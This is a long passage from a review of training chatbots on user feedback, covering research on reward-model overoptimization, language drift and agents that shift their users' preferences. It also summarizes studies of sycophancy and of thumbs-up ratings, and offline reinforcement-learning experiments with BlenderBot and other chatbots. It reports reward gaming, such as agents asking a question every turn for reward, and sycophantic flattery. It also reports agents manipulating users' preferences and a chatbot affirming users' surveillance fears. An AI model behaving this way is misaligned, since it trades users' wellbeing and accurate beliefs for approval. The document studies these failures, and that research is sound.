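*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 language models in simulated conversations that revealed the user's instructions over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received all the instructions at once, and models that went wrong did not recover. This looks like compounding error, but *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models show the drop. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained smaller models to reproduce their own single-turn behaviour in longer conversations, which brought them to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance. So the models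 mostly had the ability already, but had not learned to use it when instructions arrive over several turns.

A more direct test compares training on fixed conversation histories with training on the agent's own. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a small model that tutored a simulated student in mathematics. Accuracy was 85.0% with fixed histories and 89.3% with the agent's own, although the second figure varied by 3.4 points between runs. In a document-editing task, switching from fixed histories to the agent's own lowered the score from 33.8 to 26.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the simulated user, an ordinary language model that tended to accept poor edits. They proved that a simulator's departures from real users can also build up quadratically over a conversation.

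Developers can also rely too heavily on the agent's own conversations, because a stronger model may give unreliable guidance in a conversation written entirely by a weaker one. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) therefore treats the choice of conversations as a balance between those of the two models. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the agent begins a task and a stronger model takes over at a random turn, so the training data include recoveries from the agent's errors.

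### Replies the reward model has never scored

A reward model learns from replies that the starting policy or an earlier agent produced, so it may wrongly score the new kinds of reply that the policy produces as it is trained.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this at OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. In each pair of replies, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, then used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

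Because the labels always agreed with the gold score, the experiment doesn't cover users whose ratings don't match what they want. It isolates the errors a reward model makes when trained on limited data.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed two curves:

best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − βd)

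reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it shrinks. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Past that point, the agent is worse than before training, although its proxy score is far higher.

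For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. It is only 0.64 for N = 4, the number of replies Chai drew at a time, and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

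Well-behaved independent noise in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues think the score falls mainly because of replies outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. This explanation fits the curves, but the experiment did not test it separately.

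Later work has confirmed the rise and fall with newer methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct preference optimisation and its relatives have the same problem, even though they have no separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods' results well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for the length of replies did not remove the problem.

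Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The allowed divergence should therefore grow with log M. Allowing less wastes information in the data, and allowing more risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

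The derivation assumes that the rewards of different replies are independent and normally distributed. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy model, growth with log M fitted about as well as growth with its square root, but with noise-free labels the square root fitted better for the two larger proxies. As in 2022, the judge was a model, so these curves do not show how far a company can safely optimise against real users' heart or star ratings.

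### Guessing the worth of untried replies

A developer with a large log of old conversations may want to train an agent on it without letting the agent talk to anyone. One family of methods, Q-learning, estimates Q(x, y), the total reward to expect from giving reply y after conversation x and choosing the best replies from then on. Training moves each estimate towards

r(x, y) + γ · max Q(x′, y′).

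Here x′ is the conversation after the user's next message, the maximum is over the possible next replies y′, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The maximum of several estimates tends to be too high, even when their errors average zero. Suppose ten replies are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −0.2 and +0.2. The highest estimate will be about 0.66 on average, because it belongs to the reply with the most positive error. In general, with m equally good replies and errors spread evenly between −e and +e, the highest estimate is too high by e(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that errors from any source can cause this overestimation, and that the overestimation lowered scores in several Atari games.

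Estimation errors can change which reply the agent chooses only if they differ between replies, and *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that they may be much larger for actions that are poorly represented in the data. Suppose the log contains thousands of uses of one reply, which is worth 0.6, so its estimate is accurate. Twenty other replies never appear in the log. Each is worth 0.4, and its estimate is off by up to 0.4 in either direction. The highest of those twenty estimates averages 0.76, so the agent will choose an untried reply more than 99% of the time and get 0.4 instead of 0.6. The inflated estimate also feeds into the estimates for earlier turns, so the agent learns to steer conversations towards situations that the log covers least.

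An agent that learns while talking to users can correct its mistakes, because when it tries an overrated reply, it gets a poor reaction and lowers its estimate. With a fixed log, nothing corrects the error. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed the effect with a simulated hopping robot. Two agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps taken by a trained expert. It soon came to prefer actions the expert had not taken, and failed at the task.

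The difficulty is greater in conversation, where there are far more options. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) encountered it in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, when they trained chatbots on recorded chats and each chatbot had 20,000 possible words to choose from at every step.

Best-of-N sampling has a milder form of the same bias, since it also picks the highest of several noisy scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues reduce the bias by using one set of estimates to choose an action and another to evaluate it, but this can't supply the conversations missing from the data.

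### Drifting away from human language

Training can also change the language an agent uses, which researchers call language drift. If the reward depends only on the outcome of a conversation, and not on whether the agent uses ordinary English, the agent may gradually stop using it.

The best-known case comes from Facebook's negotiation agents, which bargained in English over how to divide a set of objects. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) reports that the agents learned from a large collection of human negotiations and became much better bargainers when the researchers trained them to maximise their goals instead of the likelihood of human text. But when the researchers updated both agents as they trained against each other, the agents' language diverged from human language. The researchers therefore trained one agent at a time against a fixed partner that only imitated people. The paper's conclusion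 lists making the agents' wording more varied "without diverging from human language" as future work.

The reward was an exact count of the points each agent won, so a more accurate reward model would not have helped. The reward was incomplete because it left out whether a person could follow the conversation. A KL penalty discourages this kind of drift. The fixed partner also limited it, because an agent that stopped writing recognisable English would have had trouble reaching a deal with that partner. This constraint is absent when both agents change together.

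### Agents that change their users

People also adapt to the agents they talk to. They may learn which phrasings work, come to expect a certain tone, or lose interest and leave. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of models that influence the outcomes they predict. If θ stands for a model and D(θ) for the data that result from deploying it, the usual practice of retraining on recent data amounts to

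θ(next) = the model with the lowest average error on D(θ(current)).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model with nearly the lowest possible error if, roughly, the data do not change too much when the model changes.

Suppose praise is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and people want 2 plus half the amount they are used to. The first agent gives none, so its users want 2. The developer retrains the agent to give 2, and its users come to want 3. Later versions give 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and approach 4. The stable point is 4, where users want the amount they get and retraining changes nothing. If each extra unit of praise instead raised the amount people want by more than one unit, praise would climb to the top of the scale.

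The developer's figures would look excellent at the stable point, because the agent predicts its users' wishes perfectly. But the figures don't measure whether people are better off wanting twice as much praise as they did at first. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest error once we count its own effect on the data. Even the optimal model need not be good for people, since it may achieve its low error by making them easier to predict. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) makes a similar criticism, that success in this framework amounts to a highly predictable population.

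#### Who stays

The data can change even if no user's preferences do, because some users leave. Suppose an agent gives long replies and starts with 500 users who like them and 500 who want short ones. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second leave each month, about 365 and 108 remain after three months. The share who like long replies has risen from 50% to 77%. A developer who retrains the agent on the remaining users' reactions will conclude that people like long replies and make the agent even less suitable for those who left.

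This bias also makes it harder to predict how new users will react. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that affect their existing users, all potential users, or both. In their worst case, existing users appear to confirm the model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite of what was predicted. They also prove that the more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from it.

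#### Rewards for changing people

The changes described so far are side effects, but training can also reward them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes in the data that a system's own behaviour causes. One of its examples is a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better, as its designers intended, or by changing its user base so that clicks are easier to predict.

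The paper calls an incentive hidden when the system behaves as if it were absent, and warns that changing the training method can reveal it. A chatbot that learns only from the immediate reaction to each reply gets no extra reward for making the user easier to please next week. If the developer starts rewarding return visits, making the user easier to please can increase the chatbot's reward. Choosing between versions by an A/B test of return visits could have a similar effect, because the winning version may have won by making more users dependent on it.

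Defining what the agent should do instead is also hard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change and can be influenced. The reward function has an extra parameter for the person's current preferences, so the same event can be good by one set of preferences and bad by another.

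Suppose a chatbot can give a user either plain help or daily companionship. The user would rate plain help at 0.6 both now and later, but would rate companionship at 0.3 today and 0.9 after a few months of it. Plain help is therefore better by today's preferences, and companionship by the later ones. Always using the later preferences rewards an agent for manipulating people into being satisfied, but always using the earlier ones would rule out changes that people may be glad of, such as learning to enjoy a difficult subject. The paper compares eight ways of defining the agent's goal and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be practical.

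These arguments show that training can reward agents for influencing users, but not how often deployed agents have learned to do so or how easily people's preferences change.

### When fresh data help, and when they don't

Distribution shift and a wrong objective can make each other worse. A proxy that is accurate on old conversations can fail on the conversations that result from training on it, as in the business-plan example. Changes in users can also make a good signal unreliable. If people come to expect praise, they may mark down an honest review they would once have welcomed, and a thumbs-up will no longer mean what it meant in the original data.

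The natural response is to keep collecting conversations with the current agent, which directly addresses three of the problems. Corrections teach the agent to recover from its own mistakes, new ratings cover replies that the reward model used to misjudge, and users' reactions show when the agent had overvalued a reply it hadn't tried before. However, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons in each round tended to reduce over-optimisation, but that some remained after four rounds.

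New data do not correct a wrong objective, such as the heart reactions Meta optimized for. Wolf and colleagues avoided this problem because their new labels came from the same gold model that defined success, so each round brought the proxy closer to the goal.

Frequent retraining may also strengthen the agent's effect on its users. In the praise example, the amount of praise rose from 2 towards 4 because every version learned from current and accurate data about its users. If the developer had stopped after the first retraining, the agent would have kept giving 2 to users who wanted 3. They would have been less satisfied, but their wishes would have changed less.

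## Studies of people: what ratings and return visits measure

A rating or a return visit is a sound reward only if it correlates with benefit to the user. Researchers have tested this by assigning people to different kinds of chatbot and by comparing users' ratings with the content of real conversations. Only one test, by Liu and colleagues, trained a model on users' reactions. The other studies can show what information the reactions contain, but not what an agent would learn from them.

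### What people ask for and what they rate highly

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey of what people want from AI, in which truthfulness came up more often than any other value. But people may feel differently when a truthful chatbot disagrees with them.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) was an early study of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. It found that language models sometimes dropped a correct answer when the user questioned it, and judged work more favourably when the user claimed to have written it. It also found that the human comparisons used to train reward models can favour replies that agree with the user even when those replies are no more truthful.

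Naveed and Fain tested how people react to sycophancy in conversation. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the unmodified model. On a test of factual questions in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Another 198 each got comments from one version on emails they had drafted, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones.

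Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality when scored by an AI grader that was not told which version had commented on them.

Participants gave lower ratings to a manner that involves more disagreement, not to correct answers as such, because the accuracy figures come from the factual test rather than from these conversations. Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the unmodified model. However, that model was already quite agreeable, and each study had only about 50 people per version, so the studies could have missed modest differences.

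### Agreeable advice and its effects

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how agreeable advice about personal conflicts affects the people who receive it. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where the forum's readers had decided against the poster.

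Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an agreeable or a disapproving chatbot for eight turns. A 2025 preprint with the same title reported two of the three experiments. The table gives the estimated effect of agreeable replies compared with disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales.

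| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Agreeable replies made participants less willing to apologise. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreeable ones. Participants also rated the agreeable replies higher and said they would come back for them, so a developer who rewarded either reaction would reinforce those replies. Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they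 don't seem to have noticed that it was siding with them. They gave replies lower ratings when they believed an AI had written them, but this belief did not weaken the replies' influence.

Cheng and colleagues think training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Their experiments did not test this, but OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 makes it plausible.

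The design has two limitations. Being less willing to apologise is a bad outcome only if the person was in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged who was in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had done so for the real ones. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval without including neutral replies, because people tended to read those as mild approval. So the results can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism.

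Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without taking sides. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found comes from the disapproving replies. It doesn't contradict their finding, because blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right.

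### Weeks of use

Harm from agreeable advice might build up over time or fade. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral or challenging one.

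But the sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives offline, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people or become more or less intellectually humble. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. The difference did not show up in the ratings people gave after each session.

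#### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined a survey, an automated analysis of conversations and a trial. The survey received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode and the rest from a random sample of voice users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend, and those who did had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up on the website, and the survey did not follow them to see whether this kind of use did them good.

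*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who finished received $100 each. The researchers randomised whether participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and whether they talked about personal topics, practical topics or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They report that none of the randomised conditions had a significant effect.

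Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the required five minutes, and those who used it more had worse outcomes in every experimental condition. In Phang and colleagues' breakdown, the heaviest users came to socialise less and showed more dependence and problematic use. A developer who rewards use, as measured by return visits, would count these people as the greatest successes. But OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the finding is only a correlation. People who visit hospitals often are less healthy than average, even though hospitals help them. Similarly, people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more, and may even have benefited from it.

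Phang and colleagues also reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. Randomisation doesn't fully support this comparison, because people's assignment may have affected how much time they spent, and matching them by time can then undo the balance that random assignment creates. Participants as a whole ended the month less lonely and socialising less, but since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT was the cause.

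Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days with a companion chatbot. On present evidence, a few weeks of use has little or no effect on the average person's social life. These trials were too short, and probably too small, to rule out serious harm to a few heavy users.

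### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in real conversations

Experiments use paid participants, who may not rate as ordinary users do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had chosen to rate. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs or that the user was handing moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. In some severe cases, Claude told users they were right to believe they were under surveillance. In others, users asked for messages to send to a romantic interest and appeared to send them word for word.

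Another Claude model rated the conversations by severity, and on a test set over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held across subject areas.

Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind was severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software. So if thumbs-up ratings reward the wrong thing, the damage is likely to be concentrated in personal advice and would barely show in a developer's overall average rating.

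Sharma and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who confide in Claude may simply be generous raters.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 AI-written prompts that invite disempowering answers, they used the model to choose the highest-scoring of 32 replies, a method called best-of-N sampling. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model neither showed the leaning in users' ratings nor corrected for it.

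Ratings also depend on more than a reply's content. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared freshly generated answers with answers replayed from storage. Replayed answers drew 62% fewer thumbs-up and 86% more thumbs-down than fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt, and even identical text got worse ratings when replayed. A reward model given only the text would have to fit this difference as noise or as an effect of the wording.

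There is better news from practical tasks. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) analysed 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through manual tasks. Users who completed their task gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.17 out of 5, as we would expect if ratings reflect usefulness. (People who liked the assistant may also have been more inclined to finish.)

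Outside annotators then rated 100 of the conversations. They agreed with one another at 0.59 but with the users at only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Either the users' ratings were noisy or the users knew things about the conversation that the transcript did not show.

### Praise and complaints in the next message

Users also give feedback in their next message, far more often than they press a rating button. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. In the later turns of longer conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, such as a rephrased request or a correction, and most of it was negative. Less than 3% of the replies that drew negative feedback were refusals.

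Praise was rare, and it was hard to interpret because it could reward harmful compliance in one group of users and good work in another. In one collection, people had come to test and compare models, and the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many were attempts to get the model to break its rules, and users praised it for going along. In the other collection, people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and the requests that led to praise were of the highest quality of all.

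Developers would also need to find this feedback automatically. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

They trained two small open models to favour replies that users had praised and avoid those that users had complained about, with mixed results. On a set of hard questions, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which collection supplied the data. The other's rose from −19.0 to −18.8 or 11.7.

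Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such tests underrate user feedback because they use other models as judges. They had models revise replies that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. In cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, the AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

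These figures probably overstate the benefit of the feedback somewhat. A model also judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checkers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also excluded complaints about personal taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, leaving about half of the complaints. But they found the same benefit when they planted known errors in good replies, where the checks were much more reliable. Users seem to supply information that models lack, at least when they point out a specific mistake. Whether training can make good use of that information is a question for tests of remedies.

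### Are users the best judges of their own interests?

Many people think ratings and return visits show whether a conversation helped the user. A user knows what the conversation was for, finds out whether the advice worked and can leave at any time, so someone who keeps coming back is presumably getting something useful. On this view, researchers who call a popular reply harmful are substituting their own values for the user's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings they found may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else. Others argue that people rate a reply within moments but live with its effects for much longer, and that the rating often doesn't match those effects.

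The final experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues provides some evidence for each side. In it, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, and their choice was reasonably well informed because they had just tried the alternatives. But they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

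It is reasonable to want a sympathetic listener, but a developer would be wrong to treat the choice as a measure of the quality of the advice, or to give everyone the sycophantic version when nearly half preferred something else.

Much of the dispute is about whether users would stand by their ratings once they knew what followed. Sharma and colleagues have some evidence from rated conversations in which the user had visibly come to harm. The share of thumbs-up was above average where users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. The method partly explains this difference, because the researchers identified the second group largely by users' expressions of regret. The difference is still consistent with the idea that users rate harmful conversations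 highly unless they notice the harm.

If that is right, ratings should be most reliable when people can check the result before they rate it, as with a finished repair or a program that runs, and least reliable for advice about their relationships or beliefs. The evidence on return visits is weaker. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would come back but did not track whether they did, and the OpenAI and MIT trial paid people to return every day. Meta found that heart reactions correlate with user retention, but both could come from users who enjoy the conversation without benefiting from it.

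## Experiments on recorded conversations

Studies of people show which replies users like, but to see what an agent would learn from users' reactions, researchers have to train one. The cheapest way is to use conversations that a deployed agent has already had. Researchers choose which recorded reactions to treat as rewards, train an agent or a scoring model on them, and then ask people to judge the new replies.

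Researchers can compare many reward functions on the same recorded conversations without deploying an agent for each one. They can also check a new agent before releasing it to the public. Jaques and colleagues cite a chatbot that Microsoft took down within 24 hours of its launch in 2016 because it had picked up offensive language.

### Rewards for sentiment, laughter and questions

Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots on a public website and recorded 14,232 exchanges over several months, each a user's message and a chatbot's reply. The chatbots differed in design, and some were trained on film dialogue and others on Reddit. Most of the log therefore came from agents quite unlike the one the researchers later trained.

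The reward was a sum of seven measures with similar weights. Five depended on the user: how positive the next message was, whether the user's mood improved during the conversation, how often the user typed "ha", how many words the user typed, and how long the conversation lasted. Another measured how close the reply was in meaning to the user's message. The last depended only on the agent, which earned half a point for using a question word such as "what" or "why" and another half for a question mark.

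The agent used Q-learning to build its replies word by word. Q-learning on a fixed log overestimates the value of replies that are not in the log, so Jaques and colleagues compared several ways of constraining it, including a KL penalty. Ninety paid raters then chatted with the agents for at least three turns each and scored them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total of 5 to 35.

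Without the penalty, the agent asked a question on every turn and filled every reply to the limit of 30 words or word fragments. Much of the text was nonsense, such as "where did you say to me?" The reward for questions was misspecified, since the agent could get it without pleasing anyone. Distribution shift caused the broken English, because the log had no replies like these.

With the penalty, the agent wrote recognisable English and became cheerful and polite. It told one user, "i'm so happy that you're not alone". Nothing in the reward mentioned politeness, so the agent had presumably learned that users respond well to it. The total rating was 11.91 for plain Q-learning and 14.67 for the best penalised version. (The five published averages for plain Q-learning add up to only 10.92, so its total may be a misprint and the real gap larger.)

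According to a footnote, the trained agents drew warmer reactions from people than the starting policy did, but did not get better quality ratings. The footnote gives no figures. A later paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), reprints the scores and includes the starting policy's total of 18.59, which is almost four points higher than the best trained agent's.

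They also repeated the experiment with a different starting policy, a log of about 45,000 exchanges, and 80 new raters, who chatted for at least six turns. This time they kept only rewards that tended to be higher for replies users had upvoted, which ruled out conversation length, and they added rewards for avoiding repetition. The starting policy again performed best.

| Agent | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
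|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Plain Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning with the lowest of five estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Q-learning limited to words drawn from the starting policy | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| KL penalty and a smoothed maximum | 14.67 | 11.30 |

In the 2020 test, people again reacted more warmly to the penalised agents than to the starting policy but rated them lower. A misspecified reward could explain this, but so could the small log. The penalised agents fell furthest below the starting policy on diversity, and the researchers suspect that they had settled on the narrow range of conversations that happened to score well in the log. A much larger log might have reduced that problem without any change to the reward.

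#### One reward at a time

The researchers also trained agents on single rewards, all with the KL penalty.

| Reward | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment from the user | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Words the user types | 13.70 | – |
| Improvement in the user's mood | 13.60 | – |
| Length of the conversation | 13.57 | – |
| Upvotes and downvotes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
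| Laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Avoiding repetition | – | 15.48 |

Jaques and colleagues concluded in 2019 that users' sentiment is a better signal than their votes, which were rare even though the site encouraged voting. The 2020 totals don't support this, since votes did slightly better than sentiment. Each total has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, so most of the differences in either column could be due to chance. The best reward in 2020 was for avoiding repetition, which doesn't involve the user's reaction.

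Some agents did not get more of the reaction they were trained to elicit. The agent rewarded for the number of words users typed did not get users to type the most, and the one rewarded for laughter mainly became supportive and cheerful. Jaques and colleagues think that 14,000 exchanges contained too little information about what makes people write more.

### Picking the reply most likely to get a reaction

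A larger log came from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Meta later published many of the conversations. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million of the chatbot's replies, and the messages users sent back, in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They trained classifiers to predict whether a user would react in a certain way, given the conversation so far and a possible reply. For example, one predicted whether the user would answer at all, and another whether the user's next message would be joyful and at least five words long.

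A smaller version of BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the system picked the one with the highest score. The researchers tested six scores based on users' reactions and, for comparison, the probability BlenderBot gave the reply. Crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one, and the majority of five votes decided each comparison. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies' behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

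In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost. The other columns give the percentage of replies with each property.

| How the system scored replies | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0 | 9.0 | 32.5 |
| BlenderBot's own probability | +3.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 | 43.0 |
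| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| Next message has 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| Next message has 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 56.0 |
| Not negative, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 60.0 |
| Positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 41.0 |
| Joyful, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 49.0 |

Rewarding any answer from the user is the same as Chai's rule of counting further messages, with K set to 1. This reward raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, and crowdworkers liked the results no better than those of ordinary BlenderBot. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies may provoke people into answering once more. Rewarding joyful messages lowered the share of controversial replies from 17% to 8.5%, and crowdworkers preferred the results to ordinary BlenderBot's by 9.5 points.

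Rewarding long messages gave the largest lead in preference votes, 12 points, so a developer who looked only at those votes would have chosen this reward. But it also raised the share of unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5%. People write at length both when they are absorbed and when they are angry, and a word count doesn't distinguish between the two.

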